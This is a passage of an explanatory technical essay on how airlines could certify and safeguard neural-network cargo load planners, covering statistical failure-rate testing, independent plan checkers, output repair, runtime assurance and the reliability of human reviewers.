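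Engineers should also measure a proof's coverage by the share of flights it covers, not the share of possible inputs. A proof for half the ODD may cover nearly all real flights, or hardly any. If engineers have no test results for the uncovered flights, they can cautiously count every one as a failure. Proofs that cover 99.9 percent of flights then show only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

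The most serious gap is a group of flights that nobody thought to include. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a US Department of Transportation white paper prepared with NASA, explain that the failure probability of an AI function is hard to calculate because many hazards come from situations that its developers did not consider in training. One remedy they suggest is to make the task less varied, for instance by using a system only at airports and on routes for which it has training data. An airline could likewise start by using a load planner on only a few regular routes. Fewer flights would then fall into rare groups, but the planner would save less work.

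### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Levy and Perl, whose proposal relies on the statistical method RoMA, describe how an authority could use such estimates to certify a system. The authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then samples disturbed inputs and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

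An airline or authority could apply the procedure without access to the network's parameters, even if the supplier keeps them secret, and could repeat the test after each update with the same range and acceptable probability. Levy and Perl stress that the acceptable probability is a value judgement, which the authority should make in public and not leave to the developer.

An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category of inputs. It draws typical inputs from the category, runs RoMA around each one, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. The next step is to weight the failure rate for each kind of disturbance by how often it occurs. One example is a car's automatic braking system, whose camera may suffer from glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. Each disturbance gets part of the total risk budget, and if one exceeds its part, the developer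 knows what to improve.

The example is a proof of concept and does not include a measured failure rate. It also shows how a certificate could promise too much:

- gRoMA tests disturbances only around images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in a clear image, that failure does not enter the average, so the developer has to add the ordinary error rate.
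- The target is one failure in a billion hours, but the test estimates failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and their errors are related.
- Separate tests for glare and scratches do not show what happens when the sun shines on a scratched lens.

A certificate for a load planner would have similar limits. The first would make the certificate especially misleading if engineers sampled only flights for which the planner already produced a good plan. The certificate would also apply only within the tested range. That range could include errors of 10 percent in declared weight, but it could not include a ramp crew's mistake after the planner has finished, because that mistake does not change the planner's input.

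### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for very rare failures. With 99 percent confidence and a tolerance of one in a billion, it requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 84,000 years at a million samples a second. The inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where test results vary most. Pai also calls such sample sizes pessimistic and notes that other methods can reduce them.

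If a system has passed every test, engineers can use a simpler calculation. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence, engineers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests when p is small. The last column below assumes an airline with 20 freighter flights a day.

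| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed without a failure | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4,100 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 410,000 years |

If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises by more than half, to about 4.7/p. The airline also has to start the tests again if it changes the planner because of the failure.

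Real flights can therefore provide good evidence about minor failures but not catastrophic ones. Simulation is much faster, and at 1,000 plans a second it could test three billion loads in about five weeks. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulator produced each kind of load as often as it occurs in service. The test would measure how often the planner breaks a limit when its inputs are correct. It would account for misplaced pallets or broken straps only if engineers had added them at realistic frequencies.

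A software change can also make a long record without failures much weaker evidence of safety. At both TUI and Alaska Airlines, such a change introduced the fault, which then affected many flights within a short time. TUI's staff had found the fault 11 days before the Birmingham flight, but the teams correcting the bookings did not work at weekends. A yearly average would have hidden the risk on the days after the change. An airline that changes a planner or the systems that supply its data should therefore treat the first flights afterwards as a separate group, for which it has little evidence.

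Engineers can reach lower failure rates by combining two safeguards. If the planner and a separate check each fail once in about 32,000 flights, and do so independently, both fail on the same flight about once in a billion. Testing each to that level takes about 95,000 trials without a failure, which is far more practical than the three billion needed to test the combined rate directly. But if a shared cause, such as a wrong weight in a common database, makes both fail once in a million flights, the combined failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than it would be if their failures were independent.

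## Checking each plan before it is used

The most practical second safeguard for a learned load planner is a plan checker, which tests each proposed plan against explicit limits before anyone uses it. With a checker, the airline only has to show that each plan is acceptable for its flight, which is a much smaller task than showing that the network is right for every possible load.

### Why checking is easier than planning

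A planner has to choose among an enormous number of possible arrangements, but a checker looks at only one. For a full MD-11 freighter with 58 ULDs, it might run these tests:

| Test | What the checker calculates | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether every ULD has one position and no position holds two ULDs | 58 ULDs |
| Position limits | Whether each ULD's type and weight suit its position | 58 ULDs |
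| Floor strength | Total weight on each stretch of floor | A few dozen sums |
| Balance | Centre of gravity with empty tanks, at taxi weight, at take-off and at landing | 4 weighted sums |
| Segregation | Distance between incompatible goods | At most 1,653 pairs of ULDs |

A computer can run all these checks in a fraction of a second, whatever method produced the plan. This matters because conventional optimisers can break limits too. *Aircraft Loading Optimization* (2021) tests a method that adds slack variables for each limit. The number of invalid positions fell only slightly when the researchers turned on the limit for shear, which is the force the load exerts across the fuselage. The limits can be written as a short program. *Aircraft Loading Optimization* (2019) does this for an Airbus loading problem with a 120-tonne aircraft, a maximum payload of 40 tonnes and a maximum shear of 22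 tonnes.

Computer scientists use the same idea in certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a witness, or evidence that the answer is correct. A separate checker accepts the answer only if the witness proves it, so a wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of a software library began rebuilding its algorithms this way in about 1995. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) proves the checkers correct, because the programs they check are too complex for such a proof.

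Suppose an airline has to divide several shipments between two holds, keeping incompatible goods apart, and uses a program to determine whether this is possible. If the program's answer is yes, the witness is the division itself. If the answer is no, the witness can be three shipments that are all incompatible with one another, since two of them would have to share a hold. In both cases the checker only has to look up pairs of shipments in a table.

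The checker can test a load plan directly. A planner's claim that no acceptable plan exists is much harder to check because it usually has no short proof. If the network wrongly reports that the last pallet does not fit, the checker cannot detect the error, which costs the airline revenue but does not make the flight less safe.

Packing is also harder to check than positions. *A Fast Optimization Approach For A Complex Real-Life 3D Multiple Bin Size* (2024) deals with packing cargo into ULDs, which is NP-hard. Its constraints include load stability, which items can bear others, and a strip along the pallet's edge that must stay clear for the locks of the cargo net. A program can use the items' dimensions to check that the strip is clear, but workers still have to judge whether a crate can bear the one above it, because that depends on the crate.

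### From proposal to take-off

In a complete system, the network receives the measured weights and proposes a position for each ULD, while conventional software calculates the load sheet.

The checker then tests the plan and either accepts it or lists the limits it breaks. It should take the weights from the scale's records, not from the network's copy. It should also test the loading order. With 26 pallets, that means calculating the balance after each pallet is loaded, to make sure the aircraft never tips onto its tail. If the checker crashes or receives no data, the system must reject the plan.

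*Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (2026), a public benchmark for trucking, places a similar check between a policy and a fleet. The policy decides whether to accept a load. A fixed program then looks for a truck that can collect and deliver it on time, allowing for yard delays and drivers' required rest. If no truck can, the fleet's schedule stays the same and the policy receives a penalty. The check protects the schedule, but a real carrier would already have promised the customer a delivery it could not make.

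If the checker rejects a load plan, a fallback planner takes over, such as a mixed-integer program or, if that fails too, a human planner. The fallback plan only has to be acceptable, not optimal, and it should go through the same checker. The airline also needs a deadline for switching to the fallback. If loading starts in 30 minutes and a human planner needs 15, staff have at most 15 minutes to try new proposals from the network.

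A qualified person then approves the plan. They can look for things the checker doesn't test, such as a damaged pallet or a late change of aircraft. If anyone moves a ULD after the approval, the plan has to go through the checker again.

The loaded aircraft may still differ from the plan. Scanning each ULD's label at its position can reveal a misplaced pallet. If the aircraft has sensors that measure the load on its wheels, they offer another check. On a 200-tonne aircraft with nose wheels 25 metres ahead of its main wheels, a centre of gravity 25 centimetres further aft than planned would reduce the load on the nose wheels by 200 × 0.25 / 25 = 2 tonnes. The sensors would not detect a swap of two pallets of equal weight, even if one contained dangerous goods, so the airline would still need the scans.

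After deployment, the airline keeps records of rejected plans, human changes, and differences between planned and measured balance. EASA suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse. Rejections are easy to count. If the checker normally rejects 2 percent of plans and the airline has 140 freighter flights a week, it should expect about three rejections a week. The airline should investigate if there are nine or more, which would happen by chance in about one week in 400.

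### Planners that correct their own output

A checker is of little use if it rejects most plans, so some researchers add a last step that brings the network's output within the limits. Van Twiller, Adulyasak and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, did this for a reinforcement-learning policy that plans the loading of a container ship. They write the limits on capacity and balance as Ax ≤ b, where x lists how much cargo goes into each part of the ship. The correction, called projection, repeats the step

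x ← x − η · Aᵀ · max(0, Ax − b),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose two sections can hold 10 tonnes between them and the network proposes 8 and 6, which is 4 tonnes too much. With η = 0.25, the first step takes 1 tonne from each section and leaves an excess of 2 tonnes. Every further step halves the excess, so the plan gets very close to the limit but never quite meets it. A strict checker could still reject it.

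The researchers tested the method on 30 voyages of a ship with room for 1,000 standard containers. Projection alone left violations of about 0.07 on their measure, and a final correction with a solver cut this to 0.004. The learned policy needed about five seconds per voyage and earned about 10 percent less than a stochastic program, which plans for many possible future demands. The stochastic program took 52 minutes on average, and anything over ten minutes is impractical for stowage planners. Policies that learned the limits only through penalties, and were then corrected by the solver, earned 13 to 28 percent less than those trained with projection.

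The fast correction in AI2STOW, the related planner for a larger ship, had failed on voyages longer than those in training. Van Twiller and colleagues fixed this by also removing any cargo above a section's capacity. All plans then stayed within limits on voyages of four, five and six ports, and profit fell by at most 1.3 percent.

However, correcting a poor planner's plans to meet the limits does not make them good plans. For a version of AI2STOW trained without projection, the solver still brought every plan within limits, but the average profit was about 60 percent lower than for the version trained with projection.

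Both ship planners work with fractions of containers, so the same method on an aircraft might put 0.6 of a pallet in one position and 0.4 in another. Moving the whole pallet to either position could break a limit again.

A planner for parcel trucks is closer to air cargo in this respect because it works with whole trailers. In *Optimization-based Learning for Dynamic Load Planning in Trucking Service Networks* (2023), Ojha, Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict how many trailers a terminal needs for each outbound destination. A linear program then finds where there are too few trailers for the parcels, and a small mixed-integer program adds as few trailers as possible. More than 98 percent of the final capacity came from the network's prediction. At the largest terminal, the repair involved about 36 whole-number decisions on average, compared with 4,475 in the full problem.

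The next table shows how much more trailer capacity each method used than the best possible plan. Where the solver had not found the best plan within 30 minutes, the comparison is with a proven lower limit instead.

| Terminal | Destinations | Network with repair | Solver after 1 s | Solver after 30 s | Solver after 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92 | 1.1% in 0.3 s | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
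| Medium | 399 | 3.8% in 1.1 s | 51% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Large | 1,602 | 5.2% in 2.5 s | 77% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The network is far better than the solver when a planner wants an answer within a second or two. Given 30 seconds, though, the solver produced better plans at every terminal, so an airline with half an hour before departure would gain little from the network's speed.

The network's plans were also steadier when parcel volumes rose in small steps, with the solver's plans changing between 9 and 18 times as much. Ojha and colleagues warn that planners are unlikely to trust a tool that returns a completely different plan after a small change. They made the network steadier by training it on plans close to an existing reference plan. All the test cases came from the same range of volumes as the training data, so the results do not show how the network would perform on an exceptional day.

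In this model, repair always works for the parcel carrier because the carrier can add another trailer. A freighter has a fixed number of positions, so its repair step might have to leave a ULD behind or hand the flight to the fallback planner.

### Systems that act in real time

There is time to test a load plan before it is used, but when a network steers an aircraft, its commands must be checked in real time. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that watches the system and the main controller's commands, and a simpler backup that takes over when a command would be unsafe.

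*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved a student pilot in an F-16 fighter in 2016. The student passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and the main controller it monitors is the pilot, but the same arrangement could monitor a network.

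The backup must take over while it can still succeed. Suppose a self-driving cargo loader approaches an aircraft at speed v and can brake at a rate a. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 2 metres if v is 2 m/s and a is 1 m/s². At that speed, once the loader is 1.5 metres away, it can no longer avoid a collision. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 2 metres from the aircraft, or 3 metres if the brakes respond half a second late. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if the system is within its limits and can stay within them. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system, including the loader's braking rate on a wet ramp.

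Some systems switch completely to the backup, while others change the command as little as possible. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a neural-network flight controller with both kinds of protection. A filter passes on each command that keeps the aircraft within limits on where it may fly and how close it may come to other aircraft, and replaces any other command with the closest safe one. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot if the aircraft breaks a different set of limits, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

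*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) names the ASTM standard F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. It describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks. Engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and backup again, which is an important advantage. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

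In reinforcement learning, researchers often call such a mechanism a shield, especially when it blocks unsafe actions during training. A shield for a planner that places pallets one by one would have to block every placement that leaves no permitted position for a later pallet. Finding those placements can be as hard as planning the load. Before loading begins, the planner can discard a plan that reaches a dead end and start again, but this is much harder once the crew has loaded 20 pallets.

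### What a checker misses

A checker that assumes the weights it receives are correct would miss errors like those in the Emirates and TUI cases. Reading the scale directly protects against errors in the planner's database but not against a faulty scale, which only a second measurement can reveal.

A checker also tests only the limits that someone has written down. A checker based on National Airlines' incomplete manual could have accepted the load that broke loose at Bagram. A learned planner may make such gaps more dangerous. Experienced staff have habits that help them avoid danger, such as preferring a forward balance. If training rewards only fuel savings and compliance with written limits, the network may not learn those habits, and it may produce plans that pass every test but that no loadmaster would have chosen. When a loadmaster objects to a plan that the checker accepted, the airline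 should find out why and consider adding a rule.

A checker can also reject too many safe plans. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe, but the checker rejects 5 percent of all plans because its margins are too wide. For every 10,000 plans, it rejects the unsafe one and 499 safe ones. Staff who have half an hour to dispatch a flight will soon look for ways around the checker, and may then release the unsafe plan too.

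Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these tests that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They also gave pilots a choice of two protection levels and an off switch.

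A load checker can use larger margins, since a rejected plan causes a delay of minutes and does not interrupt a flight. One hurried person should not be able to switch the checker off. An airline could instead require a second qualified planner to review a disputed rejection, correct any errors in the checker's data, and record the decision.

### How well people catch bad recommendations

Human approval is the safeguard whose reliability is hardest to measure. In the accident cases, the Emirates crew missed a wrong weight at four checks and the TUI pilots explained away a suspicious figure, but some Alaska Airlines crews noticed wrong weights and raised the alarm. These cases show how people miss errors but not how often, because investigators mostly study flights on which something went wrong.

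EASA points out that people can trust a tool too much or too little. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. Both tendencies could affect a load planner. If 1 in 1,000 of the plans that pass the checker still contains a serious error, an airline with 20 freighter flights a day will have one such plan about every 50 days. If ten staff share the work equally, each will see one about every 500 days, and it is hard to stay alert for an error that rare.

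An airline could measure how often its own staff catch bad plans by putting deliberate errors into realistic training exercises. If they catch all of 30 errors, the airline can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten. If they miss six, the safety argument should assume that human approval stops no more than about four bad plans in five. Staff may also do worse on a busy night than in an exercise.

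The design of the review task probably matters as well. A reviewer who sees only a green tick has nothing to check. It would be better to show the reviewer how close the plan comes to each limit and what has changed since the last version, or to ask for an estimate of the total weight before showing the software's figure.

### When verifying the network is still worthwhile

Checking each output works less well when outputs must be used quickly. A collision-avoidance network may have to issue a new advisory every second, and a pilot cannot review each one. A monitor can check them all only if its test is fast enough.

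Some outputs also have no simple test. To judge whether a turn will prevent a collision, a checker would have to predict how the encounter will unfold, which is much of the problem the network was built to solve. In such cases, proofs about the network and the aircraft together can cover many encounters in advance.

A proof is also valuable when there is no safe fallback. A freighter can wait at the terminal for a better plan, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. If the backup may have to take over in states it cannot handle, engineers need stronger evidence that the network will not lead the aircraft into them.

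At a terminal, there is usually time to check each load plan, a simple test for most limits, and a person who can take over if a plan fails. An airline would therefore do better to verify the checker first, since it is small enough to prove correct and stays the same when engineers retrain the network. A proof about the network could then be limited to showing that plans for ordinary loads always pass the checker, which would let staff count on having a usable plan half an hour before departure.
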